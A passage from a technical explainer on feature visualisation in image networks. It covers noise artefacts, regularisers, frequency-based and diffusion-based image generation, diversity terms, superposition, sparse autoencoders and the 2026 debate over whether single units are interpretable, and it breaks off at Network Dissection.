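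*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation. A network with ReLUs is exactly linear only within small regions of the space of images, because the weighted sum changes each time a unit switches on or off. The paper counted these regions along the path from an image to its adversarial version and found many, significantly more than along a path in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear over that distance, so the figure of 15 is exact for a linear unit but only suggestive for a deep one. Activation maximisation does not depend on the assumption, because it recalculates the gradient after every step. It only needs many small changes to keep adding up, which they do in practice.

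The arithmetic explains why noise can be effective, but not why it so often has a regular, grid-like texture. Much of that comes from the network's design. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace it to filters that move more than one pixel at a time. Consider a row of seven pixels and a filter (1, 1, 1) with a stride of 2. It fits in three positions, covering pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under the filter twice and the others once, so the gradient of the summed output is

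$$1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1$$

This filter responds only to brightness, not to stripes, yet every step of gradient ascent adds stripes to the image. With a stride of 1, the gradient would be 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, which is smooth. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical patterns multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others nearby, and the result looks like a checkerboard.

Strides can also cause trouble when filter positions don't overlap. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2-by-2 filter that moves two pixels at a time over a blank 16-by-16 image. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, and only one weight applies to each pixel. One pixel in every block of four therefore has a gradient of −1 and the other three have a gradient of 1. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*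 (2023) describes the extreme case, a single-pixel filter with a stride of 2. The widely used ResNet50 contains such filters. They skip three-quarters of the positions in the layer below, so those positions get no gradient through them.

Max pooling adds a less regular kind of noise. In the backward direction, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest number. In the earlier example, pooling 0, 1, 1, 0 in pairs sends the gradient to the second and third positions only. Average pooling would spread it equally across all four.

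Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine detail the gradients of a ResNet50 contained at each layer. The amount jumped at every max-pooling step, and much the same happened in an untrained copy of the network. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the amount. So at least some of the speckle in a generated image comes from the network's design rather than from anything it has learned. The gradient is still correct, because a pixel that lies under the filter twice does affect the output more than its neighbour does, though for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. Odena and colleagues suggested that these more influential pixels might also make networks easier to fool, but they did not investigate this.

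Noise remained the main obstacle in 2026. On every channel and feature that Szokalski and Modrzejewski used for tuning, the search collapsed into fine noise unless they gave it a suitable starting image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the underlying conflict mathematically. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of meeting image $x$ among natural images. They ask for a collection of images that reaches a required average activation while differing as little as possible from natural ones, and prove that it must have the form

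$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ corresponds to a higher required activation. Imagine a unit that detects wheels and a world with only three images: a photograph without a wheel, with probability 0.9 and activation 0; a photograph with a wheel, with probability 0.1 and activation 3; and a speckled image with a probability of one in a trillion and activation 12. At $\beta = 1$ the wheel makes up 69% of the collection, and the speckle is practically absent. At $\beta = 5$ nearly all of it is speckle. Plain activation maximisation ignores $p(x)$ altogether, which amounts to making $\beta$ infinite, so it would choose the speckled image however improbable it was. Most of the later work on generated images consists of ways to bring something like $p(x)$ back in.

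## Keeping generated images free of noise

The usual remedy for noise is a regulariser, which steers the search towards images that a person can interpret. In the simplest case the program no longer maximises the activation alone but

$$a(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty that is large for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. As Zhou and colleagues point out, this amounts to finding the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{a(x)-\lambda R(x)}$. The factor $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ stands in for $p(x)$, the probability of meeting an image among natural ones. Nobody can write down $p(x)$ exactly, so every regulariser relies on a rough assumption about natural images, and that assumption can affect what the picture shows.

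### Smoothing out fine detail

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while those in speckle do not. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used for reconstruction, penalises the differences between neighbours. They squared the differences, whereas Szokalski and Modrzejewski use absolute values. Three rows of six pixels show the effect of this choice:

| Row | Pixels | Absolute differences | Squared differences |
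|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual edge | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Faint speckle | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |

With squares, the penalty for a sharp edge is five times that for a gradual one, so the program tends to blur sharp edges. With absolute values, the two penalties are equal. In both columns, though, the penalty for a sharp edge is at least as large as that for the speckle, so a penalty strong enough to remove the speckle also discourages real edges. This most affects pictures of units that detect fur or mesh, because those patterns consist of fine detail.

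Another option is to blur the image slightly at every step:

$$x\leftarrow r(x)+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $r$ is the blur, but it can be almost any operation, including one that has no gradient, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey. For example, a blur might replace each pixel's value with half of that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. This turns the speckle above into uniform grey in one step, except near the ends of the row. It also turns the sharp edge into 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1, and further steps keep softening the edge unless the activation's gradient rebuilds it. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, blurs edges less.

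Some programs blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can still build up, but only if it recurs in the gradient step after step. Szokalski and Modrzejewski start with a strong blur and gradually weaken it, so that coarse shapes form before details. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, mild smoothing improved the images for ordinary channels but made those for sparse features worse.

### Random shifts and rotations

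The activation that speckle produces often depends on the exact position of every pixel. For example, suppose one unit has eight weights that alternate between 1 and −1, and another has four 1s followed by four −1s. If each unit receives an image whose pixel values, measured as differences from grey, equal its weights, both activations are 8. If both images then move one pixel to the right, with grey coming in at the left, the first unit's activation falls to −7 and the second's falls only to 5.

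A program can use this difference by moving the image at random before each step. It then maximises the average activation over a set of transformations $\tau$, such as small shifts, rotations and changes of size:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

Randomly shifting the image at each step favours broad patterns, because fine alternating ones increase the activation little on average. The shifts also weaken the grid-like texture caused by strides, because the pixels that the filters cover twice change at each step. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective.

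The assumption is that a small movement shouldn't matter much to the unit. If a unit does depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, this method will tend to hide that.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns that differ in stripe width and direction. A wave's spatial frequency is how finely its stripes alternate. The Fourier transform converts an image into one coefficient for each wave, and the inverse transform converts the coefficients back into pixels. A program can therefore adjust the coefficients instead of the pixels.

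By itself this makes no difference to plain gradient ascent. The benefit comes from giving different frequencies different weights. Let $z$ be a wave's coefficient, and write it as $z = wc$, where $w$ is a fixed weight and $c$ is the number that the program adjusts. The gradient for $c$ is $w$ times the gradient for $z$, and any change in $c$ changes $z$ by $w$ times as much. A step therefore becomes

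$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,w^2\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}$$

Photographs contain much more broad variation than fine detail, so low frequencies get larger weights. If a broad wave has a weight of 1 and a wave with stripes ten times finer has a weight of 0.1, the finer wave grows 100 times more slowly for the same gradient.

Olah and colleagues choose the weights so that all frequencies have equal energy. They also measure how strongly the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in the training images, and switch to combinations of colours that are uncorrelated. The program then works with numbers that are roughly uncorrelated across ordinary photographs, so the method is called optimising in a decorrelated basis.

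Unlike a penalty, this method doesn't change which image is best, since every image is still available. But it does change the path of the search, so it may change the local maximum where the search ends. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The images kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that it only speeds up the search. But it also seemed to reduce fine noise when all the other regularisers were turned off.

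### The Distill recipe

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* combine the Fourier method with random transformations. The procedure uses Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number according to its recent gradients:

1. Start with random Fourier coefficients in the decorrelated colours.
2. Convert them to pixels.
3. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at its edges.
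4. Shift it by a random distance of up to 16 pixels.
5. Rescale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
6. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
7. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
8. Crop off the padding.
9. Run the network, compute the gradient of the target with respect to the coefficients, and update them with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05.
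10. Repeat from the second step until there have been 2,560 updates.

In 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski still used similar techniques. They ran Adam for 100 steps at the same learning rate, with rotations of 5 degrees and shifts of one position. They tuned the settings one group at a time and kept a change only if the pictures looked better. In one case, stronger transformations and a further penalty turned a muddy texture into a clear cable-like shape. The unit's dataset examples also showed cables, which independently supported the clearer picture. Without such a check, tuning for clarity favours pictures that people find easy to recognise, whether or not they show what the unit detects.

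### Learned image generators

The regularisers above mostly control how nearby pixels relate. Nguyen and colleagues show in their survey that an image generated for "bell pepper" may therefore contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin. But a program that changes single pixels can also add another shiny patch more easily than it can arrange a whole object.

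Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced these hand-designed rules with a second network that had learned to draw. Their generator $G$ turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its training had two main aims: to rebuild photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and to make the results so realistic that another network could not tell them from real photographs. To visualise a unit, the program leaves both the generator and the network under study fixed and adjusts only the code $h$, maximising

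$$a(G(h))-\lambda\lVert h\rVert$$

The program also keeps every number in the code within a range based on the codes of real photographs. Changing one number in the code can alter the whole image, so the program can add or move an entire object, which pixel-by-pixel changes rarely do. Codes from the first fully connected layer produced coherent objects, while codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments.

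The pictures were much more realistic than earlier ones, but it was harder to tell what they showed about the network. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image generated for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But the generator had also learned from photographs, where lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might have added the grass even if the unit did not respond to it.

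Some evidence suggests that the network can override what the generator has learned. The survey describes a CaffeNet trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. The same kind of generator, trained on normal colours, produced images in the swapped colours for this network. In another case, images generated to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed branches but no bird. This led Nguyen and colleagues to test the network on a real photograph with the bird edited out. The caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed that the fault was real.

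Other results show that the generator does affect the picture. It worked well for an AlexNet trained to recognise places, but image quality fell for GoogLeNet and fell further for ResNet, whose design is even less like CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that the networks' greater depth might have weakened the gradients. Either way, a poor picture of a ResNet unit does not show that the unit has learned something vague, and comparing pictures from different networks can be misleading.

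A newer version of the idea, *DEXTER* (2025), searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate an image that activates the chosen unit. This limits the search to what a prompt can describe. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on one sparse feature of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and reached an activation of 1.4 at best, compared with about 15 for other methods.

*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from unregularised search to dataset examples. Unregularised search gives noise, while dataset examples are perfectly realistic but cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. A learned generator is close to dataset examples on this scale and has some of the same weakness.

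### Fixing the strength of each frequency

By 2023 the Distill recipe was failing on newer networks, even with many more random transformations. To find out why, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023) generated ten images for each of 1,000 classes from a vision transformer and averaged the strength of each spatial frequency. The images had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do, a problem that older networks such as VGG had not shown. Fel and colleagues suggest that in very deep networks, giving more weight to low frequencies only delays the appearance of fine detail.

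Their method, MACO, prevents this with a fixed limit. A Fourier coefficient has two parts, a magnitude $r$ and a phase $\varphi$:

$$z=r\,e^{i\varphi}$$

The magnitude is the strength of the wave, and the phase determines where its light and dark stripes fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average across a collection of photographs and adjusts only the phases. Adjusting the phases can move the stripes to form edges and shapes, but it cannot strengthen the finest stripes to create speckle. Fel and colleagues left the phase free because experiments on perception show that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO also halves the number of values to adjust and needs no $\lambda$. It uses only two random transformations, added noise and crops that average a quarter of the image, and runs for 256 steps.

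Fel and colleagues tested MACO against the older Fourier method by generating images for 500 classes from each of three networks and showing them to six other classifiers. The classifiers recognised the intended class more often with MACO in all 18 combinations of network and classifier. For images generated from one vision transformer, the best of the six classifiers was right on 96% of the MACO images and 52% of the Fourier images. People also predicted the networks' responses better with MACO.

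Making the images more realistic reduces activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise from MACO, the class logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs. The fixed magnitudes could also hide what a unit detects. They give every MACO image the same overall amount of detail at each scale, so the method cannot fill an image with fine mesh, even for a unit that detects fine mesh. Fel and colleagues accept that an image may have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant.

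Other tools now use MACO. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) use it to draw an image for the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision, then find the text that best matches the image. To check whether the images kept the information behind the decision, they measured classification accuracy on them. Accuracy was 92% for a ResNet-50 and 11% for a vision transformer, but the transformer's rose to 99% when they used sparse features in place of its own units. Natural frequencies were therefore not enough to preserve that information in the transformer's images, and the choice of what to visualise mattered more.

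### Matching the statistics of real images

MACO controls the pixels of an image but not the activations inside the network, so a generated image can still contain far more copies of an object than a photograph would. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses this by adjusting an image until the activations it produces in several layers are distributed like those of real reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation.

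Suppose a channel detects beaks and has eight positions, and that in photographs of birds it typically has one activation of 4 and seven of 0. A generated image with three beaks might give 0, 4, 0, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0. VITAL sorts both lists and compares the largest value with the largest, the second with the second, and so on. Two of the three 4s are then compared with zeros, so the average squared difference is

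$$\frac{4^2+4^2}{8}=4$$

Because sorting discards positions, an image with a single beak would have a difference of 0 wherever the beak was, and the program does not have to copy the layout of any photograph. Activation maximisation would have rewarded the extra beaks.

For a class, the references are 50 random training images from that class. For a channel inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most. These patches may share a background unrelated to the channel, such as grass behind birds. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, so that activations that did not contribute to the target's response count for little. An attribution method calculates this score by tracing the response back through the network. The program also uses random shifts and a weak total variation penalty.

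A ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of the VITAL class images to the intended class, compared with 29% of the MACO images. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the right class for 67% of the VITAL images, 13% of the MACO images and 69% of real photographs. Some scenes, such as those with ambulances and vacuum cleaners, remained hard to interpret.

Such good scores are less surprising given that the method has access to 50 photographs of the class, and they don't show how much of the picture comes from the network. In one experiment, Görgün and colleagues added images from other classes to the references. With 20 such images, CLIP's success fell from 67% to 47% and the pictures became visibly worse, but the network still put 99.9% of them in the intended class. The choice of references had therefore changed the pictures considerably without this showing in the network's classifications.

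Relevance scores involve the same trade-off between making an image recognisable and making it faithful to the network. Görgün and colleagues normally use the scores only for units inside the network, but they also tried them on class outputs. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image made without the scores showed the whole mushroom. The image made with them concentrated on the cap and the colour of its spore print, which the network seems to rely on. The whole mushroom is easier to recognise, but Görgün and colleagues regard the partial one as more faithful to the network's reasoning.

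### Sampling instead of maximising

All the methods so far look for one image that is best by some measure. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is a mistake even with a good model of natural images, because the most probable image can be quite unlike a typical one. For instance, if every pixel varies randomly around grey and is most likely to be close to it, the single most probable image is plain grey, but practically every image that you draw will be noisy. They therefore draw a whole collection of images from the distribution in the previous section, $q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$. In the example of the wheel detector, the photograph without a wheel had an activation of 0, the one with a wheel 3 and the speckled image 12. Their shares of the collection change with $\beta$:

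| β | No wheel | Wheel | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 98% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 16% | 84% |

Images generated with a small $\beta$ are natural but show little about the unit. Increasing $\beta$ makes them activate the unit more strongly, but eventually they are no longer natural. A value of about 2 works well here, but in practice nobody knows the best value in advance.

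Real images are far too numerous to list in a table, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model to draw them. Taking logarithms in the formula for $q$ and then the gradient gives

$$\nabla\log q(x)=\nabla\log p(x)+\beta\,\nabla a(x)$$

The first term on the right is the direction that makes an image more natural, which a diffusion model has learned to estimate in order to remove noise. The second is the familiar gradient of the activation. The sampler starts from pure noise and repeats four operations:

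1. The diffusion model estimates what the finished image will look like.
2. It removes a little noise, as it normally would.
3. The vision model under study calculates the activation for the estimated finished image.
4. The sampler shifts the current image slightly in the direction that raises this activation, by an amount proportional to $\beta$.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes an earlier sampler that similarly combines a step towards higher activation, a step towards realism and a little random noise for variety. The sampler of Zhou and colleagues is only approximate, because the exact correction is unknown at intermediate noise levels. They use the activation gradient computed on the estimated finished image instead. They also stop pushing the activation up once it passes a set limit.

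They tested the method on sparse features from a middle layer of a convolutional DINOv3, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts a prompt for Stable Diffusion, and tuned all three to reach similar activations. Across 100 features, the new method averaged highest on two automatic measures of image quality, though it barely beat DiffExplainer on one of them. Four people who did not know which method had made the images also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept. The new method averaged 2.9, MACO 2.0 and DiffExplainer 1.8. The raters differed widely, and one scored MACO almost as high as the new method. According to the paper's appendix, its version of MACO adjusts pixels directly, so the comparison may not be a fair test of the phase-only method.

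Sampling images at several activation strengths can show things that don't appear in the single strongest image. For one feature, images with moderate activation showed green courts and white lines, while those with the highest activation showed a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the strongest image would probably have called the feature a ball detector.

None of these measurements shows how much of a picture comes from DINOv3 and how much from the diffusion model. Fel and colleagues left learned generators out of their comparison because a generator forces images to look natural, so these methods will always score well on realism. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, one quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but the other hardly changed. They conclude that a picture should be interpreted relative to the model of natural images used to make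 it.

In another experiment, they kept a feature's activation roughly constant, between 16.1 and 17.7, while pushing the image towards a text description of a great white shark. As they pushed harder, the images' content changed greatly. A high activation therefore shows that a unit responds to a picture, but not that it responds to everything a person can recognise there. To find out which parts matter, researchers have to change parts of the picture and measure the activation again.

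## From a picture to a named concept

The pictures that Olah and colleagues generated for GoogLeNet's channels change fairly regularly with depth. *Feature Visualization* sorts them under five headings: edges in the first layer, textures in module 3a, larger patterns in 4a, parts of objects in 4b and 4c, and whole objects in 4d and 4e. Zeiler and Fergus had found a similar order in a different network by projecting activations from real photographs, so the order is unlikely to be a quirk of generated images.

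These headings describe how most of the pictures in a module look, but naming a single unit is harder. If a generated image is full of fur, the unit may respond to fur, fine parallel lines, brown or dogs. Calling it a fur detector means predicting that it will respond to fur in other colours and on other animals, and that it will mostly stay inactive when there is no fur. A picture of what activates the unit can't show whether later layers use its activation as a sign of fur.

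### Generating several images that must differ

One way to narrow down the possibilities is to generate several images for the same unit and force them to differ. Olah and colleagues do this by adding a diversity term to the quantity that the program maximises. Comparing pixels would be a poor way to measure difference, because moving a pattern slightly to one side changes almost every pixel. They borrow a measure from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of a painting. For each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer, the program multiplies their activations at every position $p$ and adds up the products:

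$$G_{ij}=\sum_p A_i(p)\,A_j(p)$$

The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records how strongly the channels respond and which of them respond in the same places, but not where those places are. The diversity term compares the tables of all the images $a$ and $b$ in the set:

$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\ne a}\frac{G_a\cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a\rVert\,\lVert G_b\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two tables. It is 1 if they are proportional and smaller if they differ. Here is a layer with only two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and three positions:

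| Image | Fur channel | Eye channel | Gram matrix, row by row | Similarity to the first image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry head | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| The same head, moved | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| Fur without eyes | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

Moving the head doesn't reduce the similarity, while removing the eyes halves it. If the unit under study depends on the eyes, removing them also lowers its activation, which favours keeping them. Otherwise, some of the images will probably lose them.

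This happened with unit 143 in module 4a, the one that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Its single generated image had eyes and only downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture. The dataset examples, which included a furry-looking spoon, later supported this. For unit 9 in module 5a, the same method produced several kinds of ball.

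The diversity term can also mislead. Olah and colleagues warn that it may add unrelated things, such as eyes, and may make the images differ in unnatural ways. For instance, the images for the ball unit did not cleanly separate footballs from golf and tennis balls. Drawing conclusions from what is missing is therefore safer. If an image without eyes activates the unit strongly, eyes aren't necessary to activate it, but eyes that appear in only one image may be there just to make that image different.

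### Units that respond to unrelated things

The diverse images for unit 55 in module 4e showed cats, foxes and car bodies, a less coherent group than fur or balls. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic, which Anthropic (2023) defines as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, giving the cat-and-car unit as an example.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has units, so it represents each concept by a combination of units and reuses the same units in different combinations. Two units are enough to represent three concepts:

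| Object in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 2 |

Unit 1 responds equally to cats and cars, so its activation can't distinguish them. But the next layer receives both units' activations and can recover all three concepts. After a ReLU, unit 1 minus unit 2 is positive only for the cat, unit 2 minus unit 1 only for the tree, and their sum minus 3 only for the car. A cat and a tree together also give 2 and 2, so the next layer wrongly detects a car. If cats and trees rarely appear together, this error has little effect on the network's performance.

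If superposition is the right explanation, no name will fit unit 1 alone. In this example, the cat detector is "unit 1 minus unit 2".

### Directions

A weighted combination like this is called a direction, because the activations of a layer can be treated as coordinates in a space with one axis per unit. Write $v(x)$ for the list of all the layer's activations on image $x$, and $d$ for the list of weights. To visualise the direction, the program maximises

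$$d\cdot v(x)=\sum_i d_i\,v_i(x)$$

A direction's activation is a weighted sum of unit activations, and its gradient is the same weighted sum of the units' gradients, so visualising a direction is no harder than visualising a single unit. When Olah and colleagues optimised an image for the sum of a black-and-white unit and a mosaic unit, the result was a black-and-white mosaic.

Deciding which directions to look at is difficult because there are infinitely many. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful ones, or whether there were any particularly meaningful ones to find. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found random directions just as meaningful as single units, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues had found single units interpretable more often than random directions. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, random directions often seemed interpretable,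 but less often than units did.

A random direction is a list of random weights, and there is no particular reason for the network to use it. If pictures made from random directions still often seem to show something, then a picture that seems to show a particular thing is weak evidence that the network uses the unit or direction to represent that thing.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding directions automatically. It is a small network trained on the activations of one layer of the larger network, which stays unchanged. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations $v$ into a list of strengths $z$, which usually has many more entries than the layer has units. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild $v$ by adding up learned directions $D_1, D_2, \dots$, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

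$$\Big\lVert v-\sum_j z_j D_j\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero or close to it. Each entry in the list is a sparse feature.

In the example with cats, trees and cars, suppose the learned directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), all of length 1. The autoencoder can rebuild a car's activations, (2, 2), from the first two directions with strengths of 2 each, a total of 4, or from the third alone with a strength of about 2.83. The penalty is lower for the second option, so the car gets its own entry. The penalty would also make the autoencoder encode a cat beside a tree as a car. The autoencoder receives only activations, so it can't recover a distinction that the layer has lost.

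To visualise a sparse feature, the program maximises one entry of $z$ instead of a unit's activation. *SALVE* does this for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained further on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For a feature that was most active on photographs of golf balls, the image changed from noise to circular shapes and then to objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

The paper then tests whether the network uses such features by changing the weights of its last layer. Each weight is multiplied by

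$$\max(0,\,1-\alpha|c_j|)$$

where $c_j$ is the contribution of the feature's direction to unit $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With $\alpha=1$, a unit with a contribution of 0.8 keeps only a fifth of its weight, while one with a contribution of 0.1 keeps nine-tenths. Suppressing the "church" feature in this way reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected the other classes.

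This is much better evidence than a picture, although churches and golf balls are easy cases. The autoencoder was attached just before the class scores, and the features were chosen because they were active for one class, so they are close to being class detectors. A feature that was active for towers is more informative, because there is no tower class. The dataset images that activated it most strongly included churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left accuracy on churches largely unchanged. The network seems to need the feature to recognise petrol pumps but not churches, perhaps because churches have other signs, such as steeples and stained glass.

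Sparse features can also mislead without a test of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. For a named feature, an obvious comparison is with features from an untrained copy of the network.

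### Comparing units with sparse features

Zhou and colleagues compared 100 random units from the convolutional DINOv3 model with 100 random features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, applied to the same model. They generated four images for each unit and feature with their diffusion sampler. GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, then graded each set for clarity on the 1-to-4 scale that human raters had used in the paper's main experiment. A score of at least 2.5 counted as a success.

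| | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 2.24 | 28% |
| Sparse features | 2.90 | 74% |

The gap is large, but no person rated the pictures of the units. For the sparse features, GPT-5.4's average rating of the sampler's images in the main experiment was 2.90, almost the same as the human raters' average. It may agree less well with people on the units' pictures, which often showed textures and fragments.

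The choice of features may also have widened the gap. GPT-5.4's average score for sparse features is 2.90 in both experiments, so both may have used the same 100 features. The paper describes those in the main experiment as "high-activation". If the units were not selected in a similar way, the comparison favoured the sparse features. The scores also measure only how clear the pictures are, so a feature could get a 4 for four clear pictures of dogs and still respond to something that dogs merely tend to have.

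### The case for single units

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish the view that single units are hopelessly mixed, challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that researchers misread the best-known examples of polysemantic units and superposition, including some that Cammarata had worked on. Cammarata presents this argument, which covers both image and language models, as a working hypothesis.

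Almost none of the units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, the image model, had seemed interpretable, which researchers took as a sign of superposition. Cammarata blames the architecture, which caused problems in the later layers, and weak tools that made these layers look even worse. Cammarata trained a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for cars in general, while the larger ones had several for different types of car. Under superposition, we would instead expect a network short of units to have more that combine unrelated things.

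Cammarata's new explanation of the cat-and-car unit, reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), is that it responds to a V shape found in both. If so, the unit looked polysemantic because people described it by the objects it responds to rather than the one shape they share. Four varied images of cats, foxes and cars can't settle this, since we would expect them under either description. A better test would be to show the unit a drawing of a plain V, or photographs of cats and cars with the V removed.

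Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models, where the units are usually called neurons. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many of the apparent mixtures seem to have grown from a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

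In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap also studied only language models. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, not only at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem to combine two unrelated subjects, and an automatic description of them didn't mention John, but the neuron adds the same name in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time.

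That last result doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept in some sentences and an unrelated one in others, but never both at once. Nobody has yet shown that the result carries over to convolutional networks, though the idea of looking at outputs could apply to them too. For the cat-and-car unit, one could check whether it raises the scores of cats and cars alike, or whether later layers combine it with other units to tell the two apart.

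Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of a sparse autoencoder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noted that the companion's figures for sparsity came from a single model, and tested 23. Larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear name, an explanation that lists so many may be hard to follow.

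According to the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Zhou and colleagues got clear pictures for only 28% of the 100 units they tested in DINOv3, a much newer network than GoogLeNet, while Cammarata reports that newer architectures make units easier to interpret. These results seem to conflict, but the two studied different networks and layers and judged the units differently. Zhou and colleagues relied on one type of picture and an automatic grader, so an unclear picture may be due to a weak tool as much as to a mixed unit. Applying Cammarata's methods to the same 100 units would show how much of the difference is due to the tools.

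### Assigning names by overlap

So far, people or language models have chosen the names by looking at pictures. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this with a score. It uses a collection of images called Broden, in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of many concepts. The program enlarges a unit's activation map to the size of the image, keeps the most strongly activated region and measures how well that region matches the pixels marked with each concept. The score is the intersection over union:

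$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

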